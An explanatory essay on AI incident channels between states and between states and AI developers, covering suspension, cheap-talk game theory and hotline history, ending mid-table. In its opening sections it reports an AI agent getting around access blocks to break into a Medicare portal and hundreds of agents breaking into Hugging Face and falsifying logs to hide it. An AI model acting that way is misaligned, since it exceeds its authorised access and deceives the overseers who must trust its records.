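# Crisis communication channels between governments, and between governments and AI developers, and what it means to suspend them

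## What a crisis channel is, and what counts as suspending one

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement for urgent communication between two named parties, with agreed contacts, equipment and occasions for use. The best-known one is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963 because ordinary diplomatic messages had proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis, as Christian Ruhl recounts in Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), and around the same time governments began to demand faster reports from the companies that build AI. The parties to a crisis channel usually distrust each other, since friendly governments have many other ways to ask each other about an incident.

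A hypothetical case shows what a crisis channel is for. Suppose a company in one country runs AI agents that get into the network of a ministry in another. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for example by opening web pages or writing and running code, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The ministry's security staff can see that an intruder has read internal files and that the traffic came from machines that a foreign company rents, but they cannot tell why it happened. The foreign government may have ordered the break-in, a criminal may have hijacked the agents, or the agents may have strayed into the network while doing a harmless task. The minister wants to respond by morning, but the right response depends on which explanation is true.

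Something close to this happened in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that an internal agent at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal kept refusing access and the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). In the server's records, this would look much like a burglary, and the innocent research question behind it would be hard to guess.

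Concealment does not prove that a person meant harm, though an investigator would normally take falsified logs as a sign of it. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The Medicare case was much less dangerous than it would have been between rivals, because Australia and the United States are allies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other, after a similar break-in, that no deliberate attack was under way. The danger he describes has two parts. *Misperception* is a mistake about what the other side did or meant, such as taking an accident for an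 attack. *Escalation* occurs when each side responds to the other's last step with a stronger one, until both are in a conflict that neither initially wanted. Misperception can cause the first step and later ones.

A channel offers four ways to interrupt this. The company's government can warn the ministry before the ministry finds the intruder itself. The ministry can ask whose agents these are and what they were doing, and the other side can explain. The two can also arrange a joint response, in which the company shuts the agents down while the ministry closes the hole and keeps the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that the proposals American and Chinese officials prepared before the September summit covered warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world, notice of acts by an autonomous system that the other side could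 misread as an attack, and joint responses. One fear behind the proposals is that automated systems on both sides will respond to each other too fast for people to intervene. A line with people at each end can do little during such an exchange, but it can help before one starts or once it pauses.

A government can receive a warning long before it receives an explanation. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal and described a weakness in its server. But according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, Australian officials had no clear understanding of what the agent had done until a technical briefing two days before Albanese made the breach public. That briefing came well over a week after the email.

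### Hotlines, notification duties and dialogues

Newspapers call nearly every crisis channel a hotline, but the word is more useful if it refers only to channels that directly link leaders or military commands. 24.hu's *Katonai forródrótot hoznak létre az USA és Kína hadseregei között* (2025) reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up military channels, which would be hotlines in this sense. The AI channel may not be one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that he expects technical staff to run it, possibly from existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems or something comparably critical.

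A *notification duty* is an obligation to tell the other party about a defined kind of event, usually within a set time. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that some American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report incidents, while the equivalent federal bills have stalled. A duty and a channel can exist without each other. Two governments may have a working line but no obligation to use it, and a company may have to report within days but have only a general mailbox to send the report to.

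Either arrangement needs a *trigger*, an agreed description of the events that call for using the channel. For lines that concern AI, the trigger will be some version of an *AI incident*, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside what its operators authorized. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for the US–China channel is an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or large economic losses, for example if an AI system hacked a hospital by accident and forced it to close. Had the Medicare breach happened between the United States and China, it would have met Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's, since Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor".

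*Dialogue* means scheduled talks on policy, which nobody can convene on demand in a crisis. The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024 according to Fudan University, were a dialogue. More than two years then passed without another round (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At the September 2026 summit, the two presidents agreed on both the incident channel and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

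People confuse the dialogue with a crisis channel because both are meant to prevent misunderstandings, but they work on different timescales. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials who have spent several months comparing their methods for testing AI models are less likely to misread each other later, but those talks don't help a ministry that has an intruder in its network now.

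Some other services that are called hotlines, or resemble them, collect reports from a large and open group of senders rather than letting two particular parties question each other and get answers. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an online portal where American consumers would tell state attorneys general about their good and bad experiences with AI products. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a website for reporting flaws in AI systems. In September 2026 the press also used the word "hotline" for two services where AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, which Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made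 one of them, and cautions that people should verify such reports because an agent can be wrong and others can manipulate what it sends. A report from any of these services might well be the first sign of an incident that later calls for a crisis channel.

### States and developers

A crisis channel for AI connects a state either with another state or with a *developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three differences make it misleading to treat a channel with a developer as a smaller version of a channel between states.

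A state can order an AI developer on its territory to report, and fine or prosecute it for keeping quiet. No one can do this to a state, so two rival governments will keep talking only if it serves their own interests. Governments do not always make full use of their power over companies. Lee and Hedlin describe a Chinese government that has broad authority over technology companies but has spread their supervision across several agencies. They also note that the United States has no federal law specifically requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. The power is also much weaker across a border. When Australia was dealing with OpenAI, an American company, its prime minister ended up raising the matter with the chief executive by phone, much as he might have with a foreign head of government.

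With AI, a developer's security team may be the first to know about an incident, whereas a Cold War government could expect to hear about its own stray missile from its armed forces. OpenAI's team found the Medicare breach only by reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had documented the breach internally by 12 August, almost a month before anyone emailed Australia. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

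In the invented case, this means that when the ministry's government calls the other government, the official who answers may know nothing about what happened. Triolo argues that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin say that American and Chinese developers do not currently supply the information a channel between the two states would need. If they are right, each government can warn the other only as quickly as its own developers inform it.

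The parties also fear different things. Two nuclear-armed rivals both fear war, which gives them a reason to keep talking even during a dispute. A company is much more afraid of prosecutors, regulators and lawsuits. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that after the Medicare breach the Australian government set up a taskforce whose work includes considering whether anyone committed a criminal offence. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", which may be the whole explanation. But the taskforce gives lawyers at other developers a reason to advise caution next time. The usual remedy is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise not to use an incident report to punish whoever made it, or to limit such use. A state has nothing comparable to offer a rival that worries about the consequences of an admission.

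### Four forms of suspension

*Suspension* is a deliberate, reversible refusal to use or answer a crisis channel, whether announced or not. This definition excludes neglect and permanently ending the arrangement. OpenAI's email, for example, was neglected for almost 36 hours in a mailbox for tips from the public until staff did their daily check. Nobody in Canberra had decided to ignore the company, though the effect on it was much the same as a refusal.

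Suppose the two governments in the invented case do have a channel, and they fell out over trade a month before the break-in. The government whose company runs the agents could have suspended the channel in any of four ways.

It could have announced that it was withdrawing and would take no calls until the dispute is over. This looks like the most hostile form of suspension, but it is in one respect the easiest to deal with, because the ministry knows that no call is coming and can go straight to the embassy or the company.

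A party can suspend a channel without announcing it, by leaving the line in working order and telling its duty officers not to answer. The caller then can't tell whether the silence is an order, a fault, or an official still waiting for permission to speak. A ministry that already half suspects an attack may take the unanswered call as further evidence of one. This form of suspension is also the easiest to deny, because if it is vague which events require using the channel, the silent party can say afterwards that this one didn't.

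A government can suspend a channel by disabling the equipment, which today would mean revoking encryption keys and closing accounts as often as unplugging a machine. Reversing this takes longer than reversing an order to a duty officer, because technicians on both sides have to restore the connection and check that it is secure. A government that changes its mind during an emergency may not be able to restore the channel in time.

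It could also have cancelled the meetings that keep the contacts current. The line would still work, and at first nothing would seem to be missing. But officials would change posts, contact lists would go out of date, and when the ministry finally called, a stranger would answer who didn't know how much he was allowed to say. Whether cancelling a meeting amounts to suspension depends on what the meeting was for. Calling off the sessions at which duty officers meet and test the line would count. The long gap after the Geneva talks of 2024 does not count, on this definition, because those talks were a dialogue and the two countries had no AI incident channel to suspend.

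All four are open to developers and to the governments that deal with them. A company can announce that it will share nothing beyond what the law demands, tell its security team not to answer officials' questions, close the accounts officials use to see its reports, or cancel a briefing. Where the law requires notification, silence may be an offence, so a company that wants to stop talking has good reason to keep filing reports but put very little in them. The Australian case suggests how much officials could miss as a result. The email of 10 September gave the agency enough to find and confirm the weakness in its server, but officials needed the briefing to understand what the agent had done.

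## When a message that costs nothing can be believed

Suppose the ministry's government uses the line, and the official at the other end says that a company's agents strayed and that nobody ordered the break-in. A government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so it is not obvious why the call should change the ministry's plans.

### The sceptic's argument

The best-known argument against believing a message that costs nothing comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. Fearon asks what stops them. He doesn't think ignorance is a sufficient answer, because a government that doesn't know what its rival would fight over can ask. German leaders in 1914 could have asked the British and Russian governments what they would do if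 Austria attacked Serbia, but the Germans would have needed a reason to believe the answers.

Applied to a crisis channel, Fearon's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Each government knows things that the other does not, such as what it ordered and what it is willing to fight over.
2. Each can gain by misrepresenting them. It may exaggerate its resolve to win concessions, conceal its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, or hide its intentions to avoid looking like the aggressor.
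3. Each knows that the other has these incentives.
4. A message that costs nothing is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true.

Conclusion: the listener learns nothing from the message and acts as it would have acted without it.

Fearon proves a version of this in a small model. State A seizes part of what it and state B are disputing, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war. A doesn't know how much B dreads war. Taking more leaves A better off if B gives in, but makes B more likely to fight. Suppose B can first announce, at no cost, what it would fight for. If A took less after some announcements than after others, every B, however timid, would make the announcement that led A to take the least, and A would learn nothing from it. So unless A chooses its demand at random, it demands the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war doesn't change.

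The proof is sound, but it assumes that B wants the same response from A whatever B's private information is, which isn't always true. Fearon concedes in his footnotes that costless announcements can matter in other kinds of bargaining, and that reputation can change the result if the states are likely enough to meet again in similar circumstances. The argument is also weaker as a forecast than it looks. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for conflict, so rivals with secrets and reasons to lie may still stay at peace. This is little help to the ministry in deciding by morning whether to believe the call.

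### How much cheap talk can convey

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that binds nobody, and that nobody can check immediately. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that people who dismiss it confuse sending a message with the consequences of sending it. The listener acts on the message, and the speaker usually cares what the listener does.

Their example is a company, Rayco, that wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, her payoff is 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which would bore her. If it is low, her payoff is 0 from the demanding job, which would overwhelm her, and 1 from the undemanding one. She therefore has no reason to lie, and Rayco can take her word. But suppose the demanding job pays better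 and her work is hard to monitor, so that she would get 2 from it even with low ability. She will then claim high ability in either case, and Rayco can't learn her ability from what she says.

Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "My ability is high" passes this test in the first version of the story but not in the second. "It was an accident" also fails, at least when every attacker wants to escape retaliation. The sceptic is right in that situation, because innocent and guilty callers alike want the ministry to believe the message.

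Other messages on the same line are easier to believe. When both governments want the agents stopped, the government whose company runs them has no reason to give a false list of the machines it is about to switch off. But an attacker could send the same list to buy time, so the ministry receiving it can trust it only as far as it already believes that both sides want the agents stopped.

Promises raise a further problem, which Farrell and Rabin illustrate with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each would keep a promise to hunt stag if she thought the other believed it. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, because she gets 8 instead of 7 if her partner hunts stag. "We will hold our fire if you hold yours" has the same weakness. The game theorist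 Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talking would still do a lot to help the hunters cooperate.

Interests often partly overlap, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses that case. A sender knows the true value of some quantity and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reports only the range in which the value lies.

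Suppose, for example, that the damage from an incident lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely as far as the victim knows, and that the responsible government wants the victim to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. Exact figures would not work, because the victim would add 10 to whatever it heard, the sender would then subtract 20, and so on. But two words can work, "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. A victim who hears "minor" will guess 35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "serious" will guess 85. A sender whose true figure is 60 wants the victim to believe 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it says "minor". A sender whose true figure is 80 wants the victim to believe 70, which is closer to 85, so it says "serious". Neither gains by lying, because using the other word would move the victim's guess by 50 points,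 and the sender wants that guess to be only 10 points below the truth.

If the sender wanted to shade the truth by only 5 points, the two sides could use three words. At 25 points or more, even two words would not be credible. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the best available signalling becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more similar.

A conversation can also convey more information than a single message can. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, the political scientist Trager cites a result by Aumann and Sergiu Hart in which one side can reveal some information only after the other has revealed some of its own. A mailbox that accepts reports but sends no replies doesn't allow this kind of exchange.

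None of this guarantees that anyone will listen. Every game of this kind has what Farrell and Rabin call a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to choose words with care. They find this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, since people normally start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then wonder why the speaker wants them to believe it. It seems less absurd for two governments that have dismissed each other's statements for years, and they could go on ignoring a channel that both would be better off using.

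### An accident or an attack

The ministry's decision can be put into numbers. The figures below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| The ministry's choice | Payoff if it was an accident | Payoff if it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Retaliate | −6 | −4 |

The worst outcome is to hold back after a real attack, because the attacker then carries on. Retaliating after an accident is also bad, since it starts a conflict with a government that intended no harm. If the ministry assigns probability *p* to an accident, its expected payoff is −10(1 − *p*) from holding back and −6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from retaliating. The first is at least as high as the second when *p* ≥ 0.5, so the ministry holds back only if it thinks an accident is at least 50% likely.

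Suppose that before any call it puts the probability of an accident at 0.4. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −6 and retaliating has an expected payoff of −4.8, so it retaliates, and in four cases out of ten it punishes a government for an accident.

If callers were always honest, the ministry would hold back after accidents, at a payoff of 0, and retaliate after attacks, at −4. Its expected payoff would rise to 0.6 × −4 = −2.4, which halves its expected loss. If every attacker also says "accident", the ministry hears "accident" every time and still thinks an accident 40% likely. It therefore retaliates, and its expected payoff returns to −4.8, which illustrates the sceptic's conclusion.

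But the message can be useful even if some attackers lie. Suppose innocent governments always say "accident" and a share *s* of attackers say it too. By Bayes' rule, a ministry that hears the word should put the probability of an accident at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*s*), which is at least one half if *s* is at most two thirds.

| Share of attackers who say "accident" | Probability of an accident after hearing it | Response to the message | Ministry's expected payoff |
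|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Hold back | −2.4 |
| One third | 67% | Hold back | −3.6 |
| Two thirds | 50% | Indifferent | −4.8 |
| All | 40% | Retaliate | −4.8 |

When the share of liars is exactly two thirds, the message can change the ministry's decision, but the ministry gains nothing on average, because the harm from wrongly sparing attackers equals the benefit of sparing the innocent. To gain much from the message, the ministry needs the share of liars to be well below that threshold.

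The threshold also depends on how suspicious the ministry was to begin with. If it had thought an accident only 20% likely, it should believe the message only if no more than a quarter of attackers would send it. So when relations are worse, callers must be more honest for a channel to be useful. The threshold also falls if some innocent callers don't call in time. If only half of them did, perhaps because the official on duty hadn't yet heard from the company, the share of attackers who could lie before the ministry should stop believing the message would fall from two thirds to one third.

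Some attackers have a reason not to pass off an attack as an accident, because they want to coerce the victim, and that fails if the victim believes the attack was accidental. Ordinary reluctance to lie may also help a little. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who bargained by talking did better than theory says ruthless liars could, and they infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. But it would be unwise to expect much of this reluctance from officials who are reading out instructions. A channel between rivals needs something that makes lying unattractive, and the literature offers three main candidates: evidence, reputation and privacy.

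### Evidence that a liar cannot cheaply give

The caller can act as well as talk. A *costly signal* is an act that a party with one intention would be willing to take and a party with another would not. Fearon lists five common ones: a government can arm, mobilize, join an alliance, keep troops abroad, or take a public position that it would be punished for at home if it backed down. All of them can show that a government is willing to fight, but an innocent caller needs acts that are easy for someone who did nothing wrong. It could hand over the logs of what the agents were told to do, or have the company shut the agents down while the ministry watches the traffic stop.

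Such an act separates the innocent from the guilty only if an innocent caller gains more from being believed than the act costs, and an attacker gains less. Suppose avoiding retaliation is worth 5 to either of them. Opening the logs costs an innocent government 1, in embarrassment and a few of the company's trade secrets. It costs an attacker 8, because real logs would contain the order and convincing forgeries take a lot of work. Only the innocent government would open them, so the ministry can believe a government that does. If avoiding retaliation were worth 9 to the attacker, it would accept the cost of 8, and opening the logs would prove nothing.

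*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two lines of economic research. One assumes that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The other, which began with Crawford and Sobel, assumes that what a speaker says has no direct effect on their own payoff, even if it is false. A phone call followed by log files combines the two kinds of communication. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) models a similar combination, in which a sender can use messages with no direct effect on their payoff and also a second kind where misreporting directly lowers it.

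An attacker can forge logs, however, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to do, and AI may make forgery easier. If a forgery costs the attacker 2 instead of 8, the signal in the example is no longer credible. Logs that the suspected party kept on its own machines are therefore weak evidence unless they match records it didn't control, such as those on the ministry's servers.

A shutdown is harder to fake, but an attacker can choose a convenient time for it. An attacker that has already copied the files it wanted loses little by switching off its agents in full view of the victim. If the shutdown is very quick, the ministry may also infer that a government able to stop the agents within minutes could have stopped them earlier.

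Silence is also hard to interpret, because an innocent government may refuse to show logs that would reveal how its companies build their models or how its spies use them. The ministry could treat a refusal as a confession if nobody could forge evidence and showing it carried no risk, since every innocent government would then show it. Outside information can make the problem worse. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants disclosed less of their private information when a public signal already made them look good. The people judging them could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. A security firm that announces too early that an incident looks accidental might let a guilty government stay quiet.

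Fearon adds that costly signals can increase the risk of war, because the acts that best demonstrate resolve, such as mobilizing troops, are themselves dangerous. This objection applies much less to logs and shutdowns, which don't bring anyone closer to fighting.

### Being believed next time

A government may also tell the truth so that its rival will believe it later. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other repeatedly over different issues. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States will therefore sometimes give up a small advantage to protect a reputation for honesty.

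Lying is not worthwhile if the gain from the lie is smaller than the probability of detection multiplied by the value of the credibility the liar would lose if caught. Suppose deceiving the ministry is worth 6 to an attacker, and investigators have an even chance of establishing the truth afterwards. The attacker will refrain from lying only if being believed in future is worth more than 12 to it. If the chance of detection is one in five, the figure rises to 30. Better forensics can therefore make a line more credible without any change to the line itself.

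This only has to deter some attackers from lying. In the ministry's case, deterring a third of them is enough for the message to change the decision.

Game theorists call a message costless if sending it has no direct cost, even when the sender's reputation is at stake. Trager (2010) illustrates this in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. A person who pays $100 to send a message has sent a costly signal. If the message is free but leads the listener to take $100 from him, the signal is costless, even though he loses the same amount. The distinction matters for crisis channels because a message of the second kind can inform a rival without troop movements or public threats.

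The reputational mechanism fails when the stakes are highest. A government planning the one attack that would settle a long conflict in its favour has a great deal to gain from a few hours of confusion and may care little about its credibility afterwards. A leader who expects to lose office, or a party that expects the other to suspend the channel soon, may also care little about future credibility. Reputation should therefore do more to keep officials honest about minor intrusions than about the attacks the ministry fears most.

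Scholars also disagree about whether governments judge each other by past conduct. Trager thinks the historical record supports the view that states care about keeping their commitments, but he lists Robert Jervis, Jonathan Mercer, James Morrow and Daryl Press as critics of the idea that reputation makes signals credible. After an AI incident, the two sides might also never agree on whether somebody lied. If an official says "it was an accident" and investigators find only that the agents had very broad instructions, his government can still say it told the truth.

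### Talking in private

In Kurizaki's model in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because it lets the threatened government back down without its own public noticing. Many theorists used to think that privacy made messages weaker, because a leader who makes a threat in public will look foolish if he backs down, which gives the other side a reason to take him seriously. Kurizaki points out that the threatened government has an audience too, and giving way to a public threat humiliates it.

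The same logic applies to a ministry deciding whether to accept an explanation. Suppose the break-in is in the newspapers, and accusations of weakness lower the minister's payoff from holding back by a further 3. He will now hold back only if he thinks an accident is at least 75% likely, instead of 50%. The message becomes useless once more than two ninths of attackers say "accident", down from two thirds. Keeping the exchange private therefore lets the ministry act on a less reliable message, although it doesn't make the caller more honest.

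Trager gives a different explanation of why private words can inform, using an episode from 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through diplomatic channels, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had made no public commitment and moved no troops, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. The Russian diplomat Kartsov attributed Russia's decision not to attack Austria to the warning from Bismarck, the German chancellor. Trager argues that the reply was believable because it put Germany's whole relationship with Russia at risk, and that Germany would have given a more pleasant answer if it had cared less about Austria.

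This helps an innocent caller less than one might hope. Germany's message was credible because it was unwelcome, whereas "It was an accident" is reassuring and puts no relationship at risk. "Those agents are ours" is closer to Germany's message, at least if the ministry hasn't yet traced the intruder, because the caller exposes itself to retaliation and demands for compensation that it might have avoided by keeping quiet. An attacker that expects to remain hidden would rather not call. So the same explanation should be more credible if it arrives before the victim has traced the break-in than if it comes in response to an accusation, although an attacker that expects to be found out anyway might call early for this reason.

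Privacy also has drawbacks. Fewer people hear a private lie, so fewer can expose it, and the liar's own public never learns that it has something to be ashamed of. The two sides also cannot count on secrecy. The emails and text messages about the Medicare breach ended up before the Australian parliament, and officials who expect this will write for that audience from the start. Silence on the line does not prove that a rival is content. In Trager's model, a determined state may choose not to reveal its determination, even though doing so would prevent a war, because a warning would give the other side time to prepare.

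### What persuaded the White House during the Berlin crisis

Most of this theory rests on models and selected historical cases. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2019) tested part of it by digitizing more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. The documents recorded what the Soviets said in public and in private, and how the White House judged Soviet resolve. They used statistical learning, in which a program learns to classify texts from examples, to measure how those judgements changed after each kind of signal.

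Material actions affected the White House's assessments most, and private statements affected them more than public ones did. This fits poorly with the older view, summarized by Katagiri and Min, that public threats are more credible because backing away from them harms the leader who made them. They argue that this view overlooks how much information policymakers receive. Public statements are noisy because a leader giving a speech is addressing citizens and allies as well as the rival, whereas a private message can be aimed more precisely at one reader.

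In a short essay on the study, the two warned against opening negotiations with a meeting between Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. They argued that the higher the level at which talks begin, the less likely they are to be really private, and the more each leader will be tempted to posture. By that reasoning, a call between technical staff might be more persuasive than a call between presidents.

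The Berlin result counts against the claim that private words never matter between enemies, since they evidently mattered to American officials during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. It is weaker evidence about the ministry's problem. The study covers one crisis and one listener, and it measured what persuaded the White House, whether or not it was true, so a skilful lie would have counted as an effective signal. It also concerned Soviet resolve, or how far the other side would go. A government that calls about a stray AI agent has to show that it did not mean to act at all, and the study did not test whether private words are as persuasive for that purpose.

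## What hotlines between states have been used for

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, leaders in Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid a nuclear war but had no quick way to tell each other so. Their messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some took many hours to arrive, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). At one point President Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had to guess what Moscow wanted. *Call me maybe*, Christian Ruhl's study for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports that the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. It also reports that Khrushchev once broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow because the usual route was too slow.

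The strategist Thomas Schelling suggested a direct line in 1958, but nothing came of the idea until the crisis frightened both governments. The United States proposed one in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and they signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The line opened on 30 August.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) commits the United States and the Soviet Union each to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages from the other's leader promptly to its own leader. A technical annex provides for a telegraph cable, with a radio circuit as backup. The Americans write in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each side supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters in its own language. Each also prepared the encryption tapes for its own messages and passed them to the other's embassy. The memorandum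 says the line is for emergencies, but it doesn't define an emergency or oblige either leader to write or answer.

The designers of the Washington-Moscow hotline chose text over speech because they thought live translation was too prone to error and that leaders who could hear each other were more likely to quarrel. The famous red telephone never existed, though Ruhl notes that even State Department officials seem to have believed in 1983 that the line could carry speech.

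The two governments have upgraded the equipment three times. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which let leaders send maps and drawings as well as text, according to the State Department's introduction to the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). They added email in 2008. A separate agreement in 1971 partly defined an emergency by listing events for which the two should use the line, such as missile launches that the other side might misread.

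### The Six-Day War

Nobody sent a message of substance on the Washington–Moscow hotline until 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange puts the arrival of his message in Washington at 7:59 that morning and counts 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June. Kosygin wanted an immediate end to the fighting and asked President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Johnson replied that he was already pressing for a ceasefire at the United Nations.

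So Johnson and Kosygin each learned early on that the other wanted the war to stop, though Johnson had reason to doubt that Moscow's intentions were friendly. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, he complained that since their first exchange Soviet press and radio had accused the United States of taking part in the attack. The White House also compared Kosygin's words with secret intelligence. In a memo reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow judged that Kosygin had perhaps considered sending more aircraft to Egypt but was reluctant to, and that he hoped a ceasefire would spare him the decision.

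Messages travelled over the hotline much faster than people answered them. On the evening of 6 June, a Soviet message took three minutes to reach Washington. Johnson approved a reply an hour and a half later, staff took another 38 minutes to send it, and it arrived five minutes after that, according to the times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. In the eight hours before that reply, the Soviet envoy at the United Nations had accepted a simple ceasefire, which Kosygin now wanted to avoid. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that Johnson's advisers would probably have accepted the earlier terms, but they decided to take advantage of the envoy's concession. The hotline's speed didn't help Kosygin much while his own diplomats in New York were taking a different position.

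On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and asked him to tell anyone who might be alarmed. The message was easy to believe because the Soviets could watch where the planes went. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that Johnson had used the hotline "for the purpose for which it was invented" (Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*). Three of the 20 messages concerned the ship, according to *The Liberty Incident*, a website that publishes many of them.

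The exchange on 10 June was much more dangerous. Israel was still advancing in Syria, and Kosygin wrote that Johnson's assurances about a halt there did not match events. He warned that if the fighting did not stop within hours, Soviet action might lead to a clash between the two powers and "a grave catastrophe". CIA director Richard Helms later said that the voices in the Situation Room were the lowest he had ever heard in such a meeting (Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*). Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, at least partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

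Historians disagree about the effect of this exchange, though not really about what happened. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the messages might have prevented a confrontation, while Miller thinks the line intensified the crisis at its most critical moment. Kosygin's threat increased the tension, but Johnson also learned from it how close Moscow was to intervening, which he needed to know. Neither scholar can say what Kosygin would have done if he had only had telegrams.

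Ruhl classed 85.7% of the messages as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages fit 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21. The State Department counts 20, so he must have divided the record slightly differently. The low share of threats is less reassuring than it looks, because a single threat caused a fleet to move.

### Later messages between Washington and Moscow

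Leaders soon used the line for other things. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as Kissinger wrote in his memoirs. Under President Jimmy Carter, Washington and Moscow exchanged 10 or perhaps 12 messages on six subjects. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) traces all six exchanges, each of which Carter started.

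| Carter's first message | Subject | What he wanted | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|---|
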